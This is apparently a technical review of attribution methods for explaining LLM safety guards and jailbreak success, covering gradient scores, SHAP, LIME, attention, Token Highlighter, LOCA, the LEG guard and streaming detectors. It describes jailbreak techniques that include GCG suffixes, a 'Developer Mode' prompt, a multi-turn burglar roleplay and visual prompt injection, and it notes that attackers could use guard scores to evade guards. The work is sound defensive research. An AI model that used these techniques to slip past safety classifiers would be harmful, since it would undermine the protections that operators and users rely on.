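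Highlighted phrases can mislead even when a test supports them. Zhou and colleagues warn that a prompt may contain several fragments that would each trigger a refusal, but their method returns only one. On OR-Bench, nearly half of the refused prompts were still refused after the rewriting. Some probably contained other triggers, and some may have been harmful requests that the model was right to refuse. A user who saw only one highlighted phrase could not tell which explanation applied.

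Lek and colleagues also warn that attackers could use detailed scores and highlights to probe a guard and evade it, which is a reason to show auditors more detail than the public.

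## Can general attribution methods explain an existing guard?

A reviewer who wants to know which words or turns led an existing guard to flag a conversation has to compute this from the trained model. General attribution methods can do this for any classifier by scoring how much each token, word or turn contributed to an output. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (2025), a survey, describes methods that examine a model's attention weights, use gradients, or change the input and observe the output.

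The reviewer first has to choose which output to explain. The difference between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits is often more informative than the probability of "unsafe". If deleting a passage lowers this difference from 7 to 4, for example, the probability falls only from 0.999 to 0.982, so the passage looks almost irrelevant even though it accounted for 3 of the 7 points. Many guards are this confident in most of their verdicts. In the formulas below, F stands for whichever output the reviewer picks.

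### Scores from gradients

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, written eᵢ for token i. The gradient ∇ᵢF contains the rate at which F changes as each of those numbers changes. The simplest score, gradient times input, is

scoreᵢ = eᵢ · ∇ᵢF

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A positive score means the token raises F, to a first approximation. Computing all the scores takes one ordinary run of the guard and one backward pass, which computes derivatives from the output back to the input. The backward pass requires the guard's weights, so the method works for a downloaded copy of Llama Guard but not for a hosted service that returns only verdicts.

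The scores can be added up over longer passages. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) applies the method to language models making safety judgements and compares the totals for the background sentences and the question. Only a model trained to reason about consequences gave significantly more weight to the question than to the background. A reviewer can add up scores by turn in the same way, leaving out the assistant's tokens if they want to mark only what the user contributed, as Subramanian and colleagues do.

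Gradients measure how the guard's score responds to small changes in the input. If either of two phrases is enough on its own for an "unsafe" verdict, slightly weakening one barely changes the guard's score, so both phrases can receive attributions close to zero.

Integrated Gradients reduces this problem by starting from a baseline e′ that carries no information, such as embeddings filled with zeros, and moving gradually to the real input:

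scoreᵢ = (eᵢ − e′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢF(e′ + t(e − e′)) dt

Here t is the fraction of the distance covered. The scores add up to F(e) − F(e′), the difference in output between the real input and the baseline. Software approximates the integral by averaging over points, often around 50, and each point takes a forward and a backward pass. The scores depend on the choice of baseline, and the guard may behave oddly at points between the baseline and the input because they do not correspond to any real text.

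Grad-ELLM, a method from *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), explains the logit of the next token a language model generates. For each input token, it combines a weight derived from attention with a gradient-based estimate of how much the token's content affects that logit. Llama Guard's verdict is its next token, so the method should work on it without modification.

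### Scores from changed inputs

A reviewer without the weights can change the conversation and run the guard again. Leave-one-turn-out deletes each turn separately. If N is the set of all turns, the score of turn i is

scoreᵢ = F(N) − F(N without i)

LIME makes many versions of the text with random parts removed, runs the guard on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. If zᵢ is 1 when part i is present and 0 when it is missing, LIME looks for the weights w that minimise

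Σ π(z) [F(z) − (w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ)]²

The sum runs over the sampled versions, and π(z) gives more influence to those that resemble the original. LIME usually also favours formulas that use few parts. The weight wᵢ is the score of part i. Because the versions are sampled at random, two analyses of the same verdict can produce different highlights.

SHAP is a family of methods for estimating Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. The Shapley value of turn i is

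φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [F(S with i) − F(S)]

Here n is the number of turns, and the sum runs over every set S of turns that excludes i. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the turns in S come before i, and the second is the change in F when turn i joins S. The formula therefore averages what turn i contributes over every possible order of adding the turns. The values add up to the difference between F for the whole conversation and F for an empty one.

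Islam and Surdeanu applied SHAP to a prompt classifier by masking groups of tokens and measuring the change in the probability of "unsafe". They added up the scores of each word's pieces and marked every word whose total was above a threshold. They set the threshold using human-style word labels from the training data, and a reviewer of an existing guard may not have such labels.

Deleting text can also create conversations that a guard would rarely receive. If the user's first turn is deleted from the burglar conversation, the assistant agrees to a rule that nobody has stated. The verdict could then change because the conversation no longer makes sense rather than because the rule is missing.

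### Different scores for the same verdict

Suppose turns A and B each state the rule that the burglar must answer like an expert, and turn C asks him about the alarm. The guard assigns the conversation a 0.9 probability of being unsafe if C appears with A, B, or both, and 0 otherwise.

Leave-one-out gives A and B a score of 0, because deleting either one leaves the other in place and the probability stays at 0.9. Deleting C reduces the probability to 0, so C scores 0.9.

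Shapley values average each turn's effect over the six orders in which the turns can be added. In four of them, C comes after at least one of the other turns and raises the probability from 0 to 0.9. A raises it only in the order C, A, B, and B only in the order C, B, A. C therefore gets 4/6 of 0.9, or 0.6, while A and B get 0.15 each.

The gradient methods need a version of this guard in which turns can be partly present, such as F = 0.9c(a + b − ab), where a, b and c range from 0 (turn absent) to 1 (turn present). The table shows the scores, with LIME fitted to all eight combinations of turns, weighted equally.

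| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Shapley values | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| LIME | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.675 |

Leave-one-out scores don't show that C needs A or B. C alone gives a probability of 0, but a reader would conclude from the scores that C produced the verdict alone. The scores also add up to exactly 0.9, so there is no sign that anything is missing.

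Shapley values give all three turns some credit but don't show how the turns combine. A guard that simply added 0.15 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.6 for C would get the same scores. Deleting A would lower that guard's probability to 0.75, while the guard in the example would stay at 0.9. Deleting both A and B would leave the additive guard at 0.6 and the example guard at 0. In the example, adding A always changes the probability by either 0 or 0.9, so A's score of 0.15 doesn't match its effect in any actual test.

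A more useful explanation here would list the smallest sets of turns that are enough to produce the verdict, which are A with C and B with C. Finding them means testing combinations of turns.

### The cost for a long conversation

The next table compares the number of runs each method needs, assuming 50 steps for Integrated Gradients, 1,000 samples for LIME and 100 random orders for sampled Shapley values. Each run of a gradient method includes a backward pass.

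| Method | Access needed | Runs for 10 turns | Runs for 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Weights | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | Weights | 50 | 50 |
| Leave-one-turn-out | Outputs | 11 | 21 |
| LIME | Outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sampled Shapley values | Outputs | up to 902 | up to 1,902 |
| Exact Shapley values | Outputs | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

Exact Shapley values for ten turns take little more computation than an estimate. LR-Guard needs 25 milliseconds per input in large batches, so the 1,024 runs for ten turns would take about 26 seconds at that speed. Twenty turns would take more than seven hours. Long conversations would also slow down each run, so these times are underestimates.

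Scoring tokens takes far more computation. The full conversations that Kim gave Qwen3Guard averaged 3,231 tokens. At that length, deleting each token separately would take 3,232 runs, or about 80 seconds at the same speed. Estimating Shapley values from 100 random orders would take about 323,000 runs, or more than two hours.

A reviewer could save time by scoring turns first and examining words only in the highest-scoring turns. But leave-one-out scoring would rule out A and B in the example before the reviewer examined any words.

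### Why researchers dispute attention weights

The guard already computes attention weights, so using them as an alternative takes little extra computation, but a high weight may not mean that a word was responsible for the output.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show which words mattered, using tasks such as classifying film reviews and answering questions. Their main models were BiLSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in both directions, with an attention layer that combines the hidden states at all the words into a single prediction. If the weights did show which words mattered, they should roughly agree with other measures of importance. But their average agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, ranged across datasets from only 0.08 to 0.47 with gradient scores and from 0.05 to 0.44 with leave-one-out scores.

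The researchers also looked for different attention weights that would produce the same prediction. For one negative film review, the model gave a high weight to the word "waste". They found another set of weights that emphasised "was" instead and gave practically the same output. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006.

One likely reason is that an attention weight applies to the hidden state at a word's position, and that state already contains information from other words. Jain and Wallace's results support this, since agreement with gradient scores rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 in a simpler network that did not mix information between words first.

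Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation. They also found alternative weights, but these did poorly in a simple diagnostic test. They therefore argued that the earlier results did not prove attention useless. Finding other weights that give the same prediction does not show that the learned weights are arbitrary.

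*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) makes the more practical argument for someone debugging a guard, that there is little reason to use attention to find the input tokens that mattered most to a prediction when other methods were designed for that purpose. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), another survey, considers the dispute unlikely to end soon.

The 2019 figures do not transfer directly to guards such as Llama Guard, which have many layers, each with several sets of attention weights. But information mixes between positions in every layer, so the main objection still applies. In Lek and colleagues' editing test, choosing words by attention also worked less well than testing each token's effect.

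### Applying attribution to the target model

The same methods can help explain why the target model complied, but F must then measure something about the target's reply. This is harder than explaining a guard, since a reply has hundreds of tokens and can express the same content in many ways.

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Token Highlighter*, use the observation that many successful jailbreaks make the target begin with an affirmation such as "Sure, here's". Their method starts by computing an "affirmation loss":

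L = −log P(y | x)

Here x is the user's prompt and y is always the sentence "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." The loss is low when the target is likely to produce that sentence. For each token in the prompt, the method then calculates the length, or norm, of the gradient:

influenceᵢ = ‖∇ᵢ log P(y | x)‖

It selects the quarter of the tokens with the highest influence and multiplies their embeddings by a number β between 0 and 1, which weakens the tokens without deleting them. The target model then answers the altered prompt. Hu and colleagues chose this over deletion because deleting tokens does more harm to answers to ordinary questions.

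The tests used six attacks built from 100 harmful instructions. On Vicuna-7B, the method cut the attacks' average success rate from 73.0% to 14.2%, compared with 24.3% for the best alternative that preserved the model's usefulness. Shrinking randomly chosen tokens worked less well, so the choice of tokens contributed to the result. On Llama 2, every defence brought the rate close to zero. Attackers who knew about the method raised their success rate on Vicuna by up to 10 percentage points. Both target models date from 2023, and the results may not hold for newer models or attacks.

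The strength of the shrinking, set by β, also matters. When Hu and colleagues combined the method with a safety reminder on Vicuna, 36.2% of attacks succeeded at a β of 0.5, and Vicuna's answers to ordinary questions beat a reference model's 65.3% of the time. At a β of 0.3, only 2.3% of attacks succeeded, but the win rate fell to 53.6%.

The method has weaker support as an explanation. A norm has no sign, so a high score shows that the affirmation is sensitive to a token, but not whether the token makes the affirmation more or less likely. Chen (2026) accordingly presents the method as a form of sensitivity analysis in *Computational Safety for Generative AI*. The method also marks a quarter of the tokens in every prompt, even a harmless one. Hu and colleagues found that in ordinary questions it marked punctuation and words such as "How" and "Please". They illustrated its use as an explanation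 with only three jailbreak prompts.

A demonstration in IBM's *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector* shows how much the highlighted words depend on the attack. In one prompt, a question about how to cause physical harm is followed by a string of nonsense. Using a Qwen model, the tool gave the invented word "componentfinite_.Redase" the highest score, 10.2. "Physical" and "harm" scored lowest, at 2.2 and 2.0, so the tool highlighted the attack rather than the harmful request.

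In a second prompt, the user casts the model as a warrior training recruits, then asks how to teach them to harm attackers. The request scored highest, at 0.32. The sentence that sets up the role scored 0.21, even though the role is the more obvious jailbreak device. The request was also the longest sentence and came last, so its content may not be the only reason for its score.

### Replies that begin like normal ones

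Token Highlighter treats an affirmative opening as a sign of compliance. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found this sign unreliable in some reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Two such models derived from DeepSeek-R1 usually began with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they later refused. A score that explains this opening would give little information about why the model eventually complied.

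The first token can still change the outcome, even though its usual form does not reveal what the outcome will be. When Yang and colleagues forced the first token to be a safety-related word such as "Safety", the attack success rate fell from 37.4% to 4.5% on one model and from 49.2% to 20.1% on the other.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, explain mathematically when attribution from the first token fails. They studied visual prompt injection, in which an attacker makes small changes to an image so that a model that reads images and text produces a reply of the attacker's choosing. Hiding a few parts of the image was often enough to stop the attack, so the researchers looked for a quick way to find those parts. One option was to take the gradient of the first output token's probability. But if the attacked reply starts with the same token t₁ as the normal reply,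 for example "I", then

∇ᵢ log P(t₁ | attacked image) = ∇ᵢ log P(t₁ | clean image) + O(ε)

where ε is the size of the change to the image. The two gradients are almost identical, so the scores mostly reflect why the model would normally begin with "I". What the attacker added is lost in the small remaining term.

Zhang and colleagues instead measured how each part of the image affected the size of the model's last hidden state before the first token, and hid the highest-scoring parts. When the attacked reply began differently from the normal one, hiding parts chosen by either the first-token scores or the new scores reduced attack success to 0.91%. When the two replies began with the same token, 30.91% of attacks succeeded with the first-token scores and 24.55% with the new ones. The new scores were therefore only a partial fix, although the paper includes a proof that they should rank the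 parts almost as well as a gradient of the whole reply. The proof assumes that the model behaves almost linearly near the input.

The experiment used images, but the burglar conversation has the same problem. Its last reply begins with two sentences of scene-setting that would also fit a harmless continuation. A score based on the first token would explain why the target continued the story, not why it gave the alarm instructions. Guards such as Llama Guard avoid this problem because their first output token is the verdict.

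A reviewer who already has the transcript could instead set F to the log probability of the harmful sentences themselves. Zhang and colleagues consider a gradient through the whole reply too slow for live defence, but a reviewer examining one case would have time for it. The calculation would still keep the assistant's earlier replies fixed, so much of the credit could go to the reply in which the target agreed to the rule, although that reply exists only because of the user's first message. Counterfactual replay avoids this problem.

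### Comparing the meaning of whole replies

Attribution can also use the meaning of the entire reply. In Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady's *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025), the method, ConceptX, scores only the "concepts" in a prompt, meaning content words with many links in a large knowledge graph. It removes or replaces different combinations of these words, has the target answer each version, and estimates scores in the manner of Shapley values. For a set S of remaining concepts, the value is

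v(S) = cos(E(reply to S), E(t))

E converts text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cosine measures how similar two lists are. The comparison text t can be the original reply, a reference reply or a description such as "harmful". Replacing words with neutral alternatives keeps the sentence grammatical, which addresses one problem with deletion.

Amara and colleagues used the scores to defend Mistral-7B against 1,113 jailbreak prompts, each under 60 tokens. They changed the highest-scoring word or concept in each prompt and had the model answer again.

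| Change to the prompt | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Remove a random token | 38.3% |
| Remove the top token from TokenSHAP, a token-level method | 31.2% |
| Remove the top concept from the best version of ConceptX | 24.2% |
| Remove the word GPT-4o mini names as responsible | 23.3% |
| Add a safety reminder instead | 22.3% |

Removing a random token achieved more than a third of ConceptX's improvement. Part of the remaining difference may come from ConceptX considering only content words, while the random choice could also fall on words such as "the". Asking GPT-4o mini for the responsible word worked about as well as ConceptX.

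Deleting a word can also make the reply safer without revealing the jailbreak technique. For example, removing a drug's name from a request can make the answer harmless because the request no longer mentions the drug. This would identify the request's topic but not the wording that got the target to answer. ConceptX can also miss words such as "not", which carry little content but can reverse a sentence's meaning, and the computation it needs still grows exponentially with the number of concepts.

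### Nonsense suffixes are easier to find

In *Explain-Delete-Defend* (2025), Djema, Fouchal and Flauzac applied SHAP to both a guard-like filter and a target model. They attacked with GCG, which appends up to 20 mostly meaningless tokens to a harmful request. The study appeared in a minor conference series and leaves some important details unclear, so its figures warrant caution.

For the filter, the researchers used SHAP to find the tokens that most supported a "safe" verdict, deleted them and ran the filter again. This caught about 75% of the attacks, but only after deleting 55% of the prompt. When they deleted at most a quarter, detection fell below 40% for suffixes of eight tokens or more. An existing method that tests a random 30% of shortened prompts caught over 90%.

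The results for the target model, Vicuna-7B, look much better. Deleting the top 5% of tokens reduced harmful replies from 100% to 20%, and deleting the top 20% reduced them to about 5%. But the study does not compare this with deleting random tokens, and its judge counted nonsensical and empty replies as harmless. Some of the drop in harmful replies may therefore come from damaging the prompt.

The paper also reports that SHAP ranks all 20 suffix tokens in the top 5%. That would require a prompt of at least 400 tokens, far longer than a short request with a 20-token suffix. The reported figure falls as more of the ranking is included, which cannot happen if it measures the share of suffix tokens found. It may instead be the share of top-ranked tokens that belong to the suffix. The claim that the defence needs only two runs of the filter seems to leave out the runs that SHAP requires.

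Even if the figures are right, they are weak evidence about persuasive attacks. A GCG suffix is separate from the request, so deleting the suffix leaves the request intact, and the target can again detect that it is harmful. GCG also picks its tokens using the gradient of the loss for an affirmative reply, which is almost the same quantity that Token Highlighter measures, so high scores on those tokens are unsurprising.

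A sentence in persuasive prose may both set up a story and describe what the user wants. Several sentences may support the same pretext, so deleting one has little effect, as with A and B in the earlier example. Multi-turn attacks add another difficulty because part of the persuasion may be in the target model's own replies.

### Explanations from hidden states

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) presents LOCA, a method that looks for a small set of changes inside the target model that would make it refuse. LOCA needs the target's weights, a sparse autoencoder to supply the features, and two prompts: a harmful request that the target refuses and a jailbreak version that succeeds.

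The method matches the tokens of the two prompts, then estimates the effect of making the jailbreak's hidden state at one token more like the refused prompt's along one feature:

effect ≈ [∇D · v] × [(h_refused − h_jailbreak) · v]

D measures the difference between the two prompts' predictions for the first output token, h is a hidden state, v is the direction of the feature, and the gradient is taken at the jailbreak's hidden state. LOCA makes the change that should reduce D the most, recalculates every effect and repeats. It recalculates because one change can alter the importance of another, which a single ranking would miss.

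In Llama 3.1 8B, about six changes restored the refusal on average, while two earlier methods often had not restored it after 20. Kumar and Ahuja usually counted a refusal as restored when the first output token matched the model's first output token for the refused prompt. They acknowledge that this shortcut sometimes fails.

One jailbreak told the model to operate in a "Developer Mode" and asked how to obtain illegal firearms. LOCA restored the refusal with two changes in a middle layer, strengthening a feature associated with harmful requests and weakening one associated with harmless programming questions. This suggests that the prompt worked partly by making the request resemble a coding task.

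Such an explanation may not give a reviewer a passage to highlight. In the middle layers, LOCA mostly changed hidden states at punctuation marks and at the formatting tokens after the user's message, where the model had already combined information from earlier words. In early layers, it more often changed hidden states at the user's own words, but Kumar and Ahuja found the features there harder to interpret. Their tests also used single prompts with a refused counterpart, and a reviewer of the burglar conversation would have to write that counterpart.

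## Can a guard be trained to mark the words behind its verdict?

Developers can train a guard to output the responsible words along with its verdict, instead of searching for those words after the guard is trained. Islam and Surdeanu built the Lightweight Explainable Guardrail (LEG) to do this for single prompts. It labels the whole prompt, and each word in it, as safe or unsafe. Its three versions have between 22 million and 304 million parameters, while WildGuard has seven billion.

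### One encoder, two outputs

LEG uses DeBERTa-v3, an encoder, which is a language model that reads a text in both directions and computes a hidden state for each token but does not write a reply. Two small classifiers use these hidden states. One labels each token, and the other pools all the states into one summary and uses it to label the prompt. LEG therefore needs only one pass through the encoder to produce both the verdict and the marked words.

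Both classifiers adjust the same encoder during training, so learning to recognise harmful words can improve the verdicts. But the word labels do not feed into the verdict, so LEG could mark "steal" in a prompt while its verdict depended mainly on "account". Only a test can show whether the marked words explain the verdict.

The training loss combines the errors on the two tasks:

L = L_prompt / (2σ₁²) + L_words / (2σ₂²) + log σ₁ + log σ₂

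Training adjusts σ₁ and σ₂ along with the rest of the model. A larger σ gives a task less weight, and the log terms stop σ from growing without limit. The derivative with respect to σ₁ is zero when σ₁² = L_prompt, and likewise σ₂² settles at the loss for marking words. Near that point, a 10% reduction in the word loss lowers the total loss about as much as a 10% reduction in the verdict loss, even if one is much larger than the other.

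Each task's loss is a cross-entropy with an extra penalty. For one token it is

loss = [1 + δ(1 − p)^γ] × CE

Here CE is the ordinary cross-entropy, p is the probability LEG gives to the correct label, and γ controls how quickly the penalty fades as p rises. The factor δ measures how one-sided the token's use is in the training data:

δ = |c_safe − c_unsafe| / (c_safe + c_unsafe + ε)

The two counts are how often the token appears in safe and unsafe contexts, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If "kill" appears in 90 unsafe contexts and 10 safe ones, δ is 0.8. Suppose a prompt asks how to kill someone, and LEG gives "kill" only a 0.3 probability of being unsafe. With γ at 2, the penalty raises the loss by 39%. In a question about killing a computer process, the correct label for "kill" is "safe", even though the word usually appears in unsafe contexts, so δ becomes 0 and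 only the ordinary loss remains.

The extra penalty seems to matter little. Islam and Surdeanu trained LEG with and without it and compared 36 pairs of scores. LEG did better with the penalty in 22 of them, including 17 of the 24 where the training and test data came from different datasets, but only 5 of the 12 where both came from the same dataset.

### How GPT-4o-mini labels the words

LEG learns from three datasets of prompts: AEGIS2.0, WildGuardMix (the data behind WildGuard) and ToxicChat, which contains real user messages to chatbots, fewer than 7% of them unsafe. All three came with labels only for whole prompts, so Islam and Surdeanu used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to label individual words.

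A model asked why a prompt is unsafe may accept the premise and find something to list even in a harmless prompt. The researchers used this tendency, known as confirmation bias, to filter word labels. They asked GPT-4o-mini why each prompt was safe and, separately, why it was unsafe. Each time, the model had to give its own judgement and list the words that supported it. The researchers kept only the words it listed both times, and only if both judgements matched the dataset's label, which meant that the model had rejected the false premise.

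The example prompt is "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data". Asked why this was safe, GPT-4o-mini labeled it unsafe and listed "hack into" and "steal personal data". Asked why it was unsafe, it listed "hack", "steal personal data" and "account". The words in both lists, "hack", "steal", "personal" and "data", count as unsafe. The rest of the prompt counts as safe, including "into" and "account", which each appear in only one list.

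This produced word labels for 65.7% of the prompts in AEGIS2.0, 66.7% in WildGuardMix and 85.8% in ToxicChat. LEG learns only the verdict from the remaining prompts. Many of these are probably ambiguous, so LEG may get the least training in marking words on the prompts where a reviewer would most want help.

The filter also checks GPT-4o-mini's judgement of the prompt more strictly than its choice of words. The model can correctly judge a prompt unsafe twice and still pick the same irrelevant word both times.

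To check GPT-4o-mini's labels, one human expert marked the unsafe words in 50 prompts from each test set. Agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54 on AEGIS2.0, 0.55 on WildGuardMix and 0.44 on ToxicChat. Most disagreements were about where a phrase ends. For instance, GPT-4o-mini would mark "kill" where the expert marked "kill someone". With only one expert, there is no way to tell how closely two people would have agreed with each other.

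Islam and Surdeanu also trained LEG on labels from three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. A word was marked only if all three models selected it. LEG matched the expert's markings less well with these labels. But both the models and the labeling method changed, so the comparison does not show that the pair of opposing questions caused the difference.

### Why LIME and SHAP score so low

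The next table shows how well each method reproduced the generated word labels, as word-level F1. Each classifier was the larger version, and its training and test data came from the same dataset.

| Method | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEG | 79.6 | 75.8 | 66.0 |
| Word classifier without a verdict | 69.5 | 70.4 | 45.5 |
| SHAP | 45.9 | 39.9 | 21.5 |
| LIME | 31.7 | 33.4 | 17.7 |

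Islam and Surdeanu conclude that applying LIME or SHAP to a finished classifier is less effective than training a guard to mark words, but the scores support this only weakly. LIME and SHAP explained a separate classifier, which uses the same kind of encoder as LEG but learned only to give verdicts. If that classifier responds to "account", a correct explanation must mark that word, but the scoring counts this as an error because GPT-4o-mini's labels leave it out. LEG had also trained on thousands of examples labeled by GPT-4o-mini, while LIME and SHAP used those labels only to set a threshold.

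The word classifier in the second row labels words but never gives a verdict on a prompt, so its marks cannot explain one. It still scored 24 to 30 points higher than SHAP. These F1 scores therefore measure plausibility, which is how well the marks match the words an outside reader would choose. They provide little evidence of faithfulness, which is whether the marked words influenced the verdict.

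The comparison between LEG and the word classifier is more informative, because both learned from the same word labels. Adding the verdict task raised word-level F1 by 5 to 21 points. Some of that gain could come from the extra prompts that have only a verdict label. But the largest gain was on ToxicChat, where such prompts are rarest, so learning the two tasks together probably helped.

Marking words did not make the larger LEG's verdicts worse. Its prompt-level F1 was 87.5 on AEGIS2.0, 87.7 on WildGuardMix and 78.6 on ToxicChat, compared with 87.4, 87.1 and 74.5 for the classifier that gives only verdicts. But the 86-million-parameter version's F1 on ToxicChat fell from 76.6 to 68.7. Only 54% of its flags there were correct, and a different threshold raised its F1 to 75.

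On XSTest's 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, the larger LEG trained on WildGuardMix raised 4 false alarms, compared with 16 for the verdict-only classifier. With AEGIS2.0 as the training data, LEG raised 55 and the classifier 84. Word labels may therefore help a guard learn when a word such as "kill" is harmless. XSTest has no word labels, so the test does not show which words LEG marked when it raised a false alarm.

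### Prompts from other datasets

In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) argue that LEG's encoder limits how well it can mark words. Their guard, ARBITER, has eight billion parameters and learns from the same word labels. It writes an argument for a safe reading and one for an unsafe reading, compares them, and then lists the unsafe phrases. Its successor, LR-Guard, makes the comparison in its hidden states instead of writing it out. Islam and colleagues tested all three guards on each dataset.

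| Training data | Guard | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | LEG | 79.6 | 66.7 | 63.2 |
| | ARBITER | 76.4 | 72.4 | 67.6 |
| | LR-Guard | 77.7 | 72.9 | 68.6 |
| WildGuardMix | LEG | 76.9 | 75.8 | 61.6 |
| | ARBITER | 76.2 | 78.1 | 68.2 |
| | LR-Guard | 77.8 | 78.2 | 68.3 |
| ToxicChat | LEG | 52.8 | 38.1 | 66.0 |
| | ARBITER | 65.0 | 62.7 | 66.7 |
| | LR-Guard | 63.7 | 62.2 | 65.7 |

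On familiar data, LEG stays within about three points of both larger guards and beats them on AEGIS2.0. It falls further behind mainly when it has been trained on ToxicChat, which contains few unsafe prompts and so few examples of unsafe words. With that training, LEG scores only 38.1 on WildGuardMix, while the word classifier without a verdict scores 47.9. This contradicts Islam and Surdeanu's claim that LEG consistently beats that classifier on unfamiliar data.

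On an Nvidia H100 processor, LEG takes 14.6 milliseconds per prompt, including the time to mark words, compared with half a second for LR-Guard and almost ten seconds for ARBITER. The smallest version of LEG takes 7.8 milliseconds. Every version is fast enough for an operator to run on every message.

All of these F1 scores are measured against GPT-4o-mini's labels. Against the human expert's markings, LEG's scores fall to 66.1 on AEGIS2.0, 58.4 on WildGuardMix and 50.4 on ToxicChat. GPT-4o-mini scored 53.3, 54.9 and 51.0 when asked directly for the unsafe words. Islam and Surdeanu take this as evidence that LEG can surpass the model that labelled its training data. However, GPT-4o-mini produced the training labels by answering the two opposing questions, not one direct request, and the paper doesn't report an F1 for those labels against the expert's markings. Fifty prompts per dataset are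 also too few for a gap of three or four points to be strong evidence.

### Masking the marked words

To test faithfulness, Islam and Surdeanu masked the one, two or three marked words LEG was most confident in, then ran LEG again. The table shows the resulting prompt-level F1 for one run of the larger LEG, again with training and test data from the same dataset.

| Words masked | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
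|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 88.0 | 79.8 |
| Top 1 | 66.1 | 83.9 | 70.9 |
| Top 2 | 50.3 | 80.2 | 63.2 |
| Top 3 | 37.8 | 77.7 | 56.8 |

F1 doesn't show how many verdicts changed. If LEG's precision and recall were about equal before masking, then masking the three words it was most confident about removed roughly 70% of its correct flags on AEGIS2.0, but only 20% to 30% on WildGuardMix. Those words were not necessary for most of its correct flags on WildGuardMix.

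The prompts seem to explain much of this difference, because masking three words reduced LEG's F1 much more on AEGIS2.0 than on WildGuardMix, whichever of the three datasets LEG was trained on. WildGuardMix includes many adversarial prompts, which may contain several passages that are each enough to trigger a flag. Masking every marked word would show whether the remaining evidence was in words LEG had marked or missed, but the test masks no more than three.

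Islam and Surdeanu conclude that LEG's explanations are faithful. The drop on AEGIS2.0 is evidence that the verdict depends on the marked words, but the test lacks a control that masks randomly chosen words. Masking damages a short prompt whichever words it removes. The hacking request has twelve words, four of them labelled unsafe, so masking three at random would remove at least one unsafe word about 75% of the time. A more informative control would mask only unmarked words, such as "account", and measure how often the verdict changed.

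Masking can also remove the harm. Without "hack" and "steal", the example no longer clearly asks for anything illegal, and a good guard should call it safe. The test still counts the prompt as unsafe, so LEG's F1 falls even when its new verdict is reasonable. Llama Guard might well change its verdict on the same masked prompt, although it didn't use LEG's word labels to reach that verdict. The test shows that LEG's verdicts depend on harmful wording, but masking words from any good list of harmful words might lower F1 almost as much.

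Islam and Surdeanu did not run the masking test on the words chosen by LIME and SHAP. A fair comparison would mask those words in the verdict-only classifier that the two methods were explaining. Without that comparison, the paper has no evidence that LEG's marks are more faithful than those of LIME and SHAP.

### Harm without a harmful word

LEG can detect a harmful prompt without accurately marking the words that make it harmful. On WildGuardMix prompts about copyright violations, the 86-million-parameter version had a prompt-level F1 of 87.3 but a word-level F1 of 47.7. For violence, the figures were 98.7 and 67.6. A request to reproduce a novel may consist entirely of ordinary words, so it is unclear which ones a guard should mark.

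Copyright was also the hardest topic for LEG to learn from examples of other topics. When Islam and Surdeanu removed it and three other topics from the training data, word-level F1 for copyright fell to 40.4 and prompt-level F1 to 62.2. Scores for violence, fraud and false information hardly changed, which suggests that LEG learned more than a fixed vocabulary for each topic.

Multi-turn jailbreaks make this difficulty worse. If LEG ran on each user message of the burglar conversation separately, it could mark the threat, but the rule and the final question contain no obviously harmful word. LEG also never receives the target's replies, so it cannot mark the alarm instructions.

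Training LEG on whole conversations would require a different kind of label, because its current labels are lists of unsafe words built from GPT-4o-mini's answers. A list of words cannot show when the harm comes from a combination of turns.

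## Do detectors that score each token or turn find the cause?

Streaming detectors score each token of a reply as the target generates it, so they can show where the reply becomes harmful, which LEG cannot do. Other monitors score whole turns as a conversation grows. Developers built most of these systems to stop harm early, so the first alarm usually marks where harm appears. The message that led the target to produce it may have come several turns earlier.

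### What the first alarm marks

For token i of a reply, a streaming detector computes

sᵢ = P(harmful | conversation, t₁, …, tᵢ)

where t₁ to tᵢ are the tokens written so far. In the simplest version, the detector raises an alarm at the first token whose score reaches a threshold. If its training labels are "safe" up to the start of the harmful text and "unsafe" from then on, the first alarm is an estimate of the onset.

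A long reply gives a detector many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged one harmless token in a thousand, independently, it would raise at least one alarm in 39% of harmless 500-token replies. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard therefore raises an alarm only when it labels two tokens in a row "unsafe" or "controversial". If errors were independent, this would reduce the 39% to about 0.05%. Errors on neighbouring tokens probably occur together, so the real benefit is smaller.

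The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes two small classifiers on top of a Qwen3 language model, one for the user's message and one for the reply. The first gives a single label at the end of the message, so it doesn't show which part of the message is harmful. The second labels each token of the reply.

### How Qwen3Guard gets its token labels

The Qwen team starts with replies that already have the label "unsafe" or "controversial" as a whole, and finds the boundary in each one automatically:

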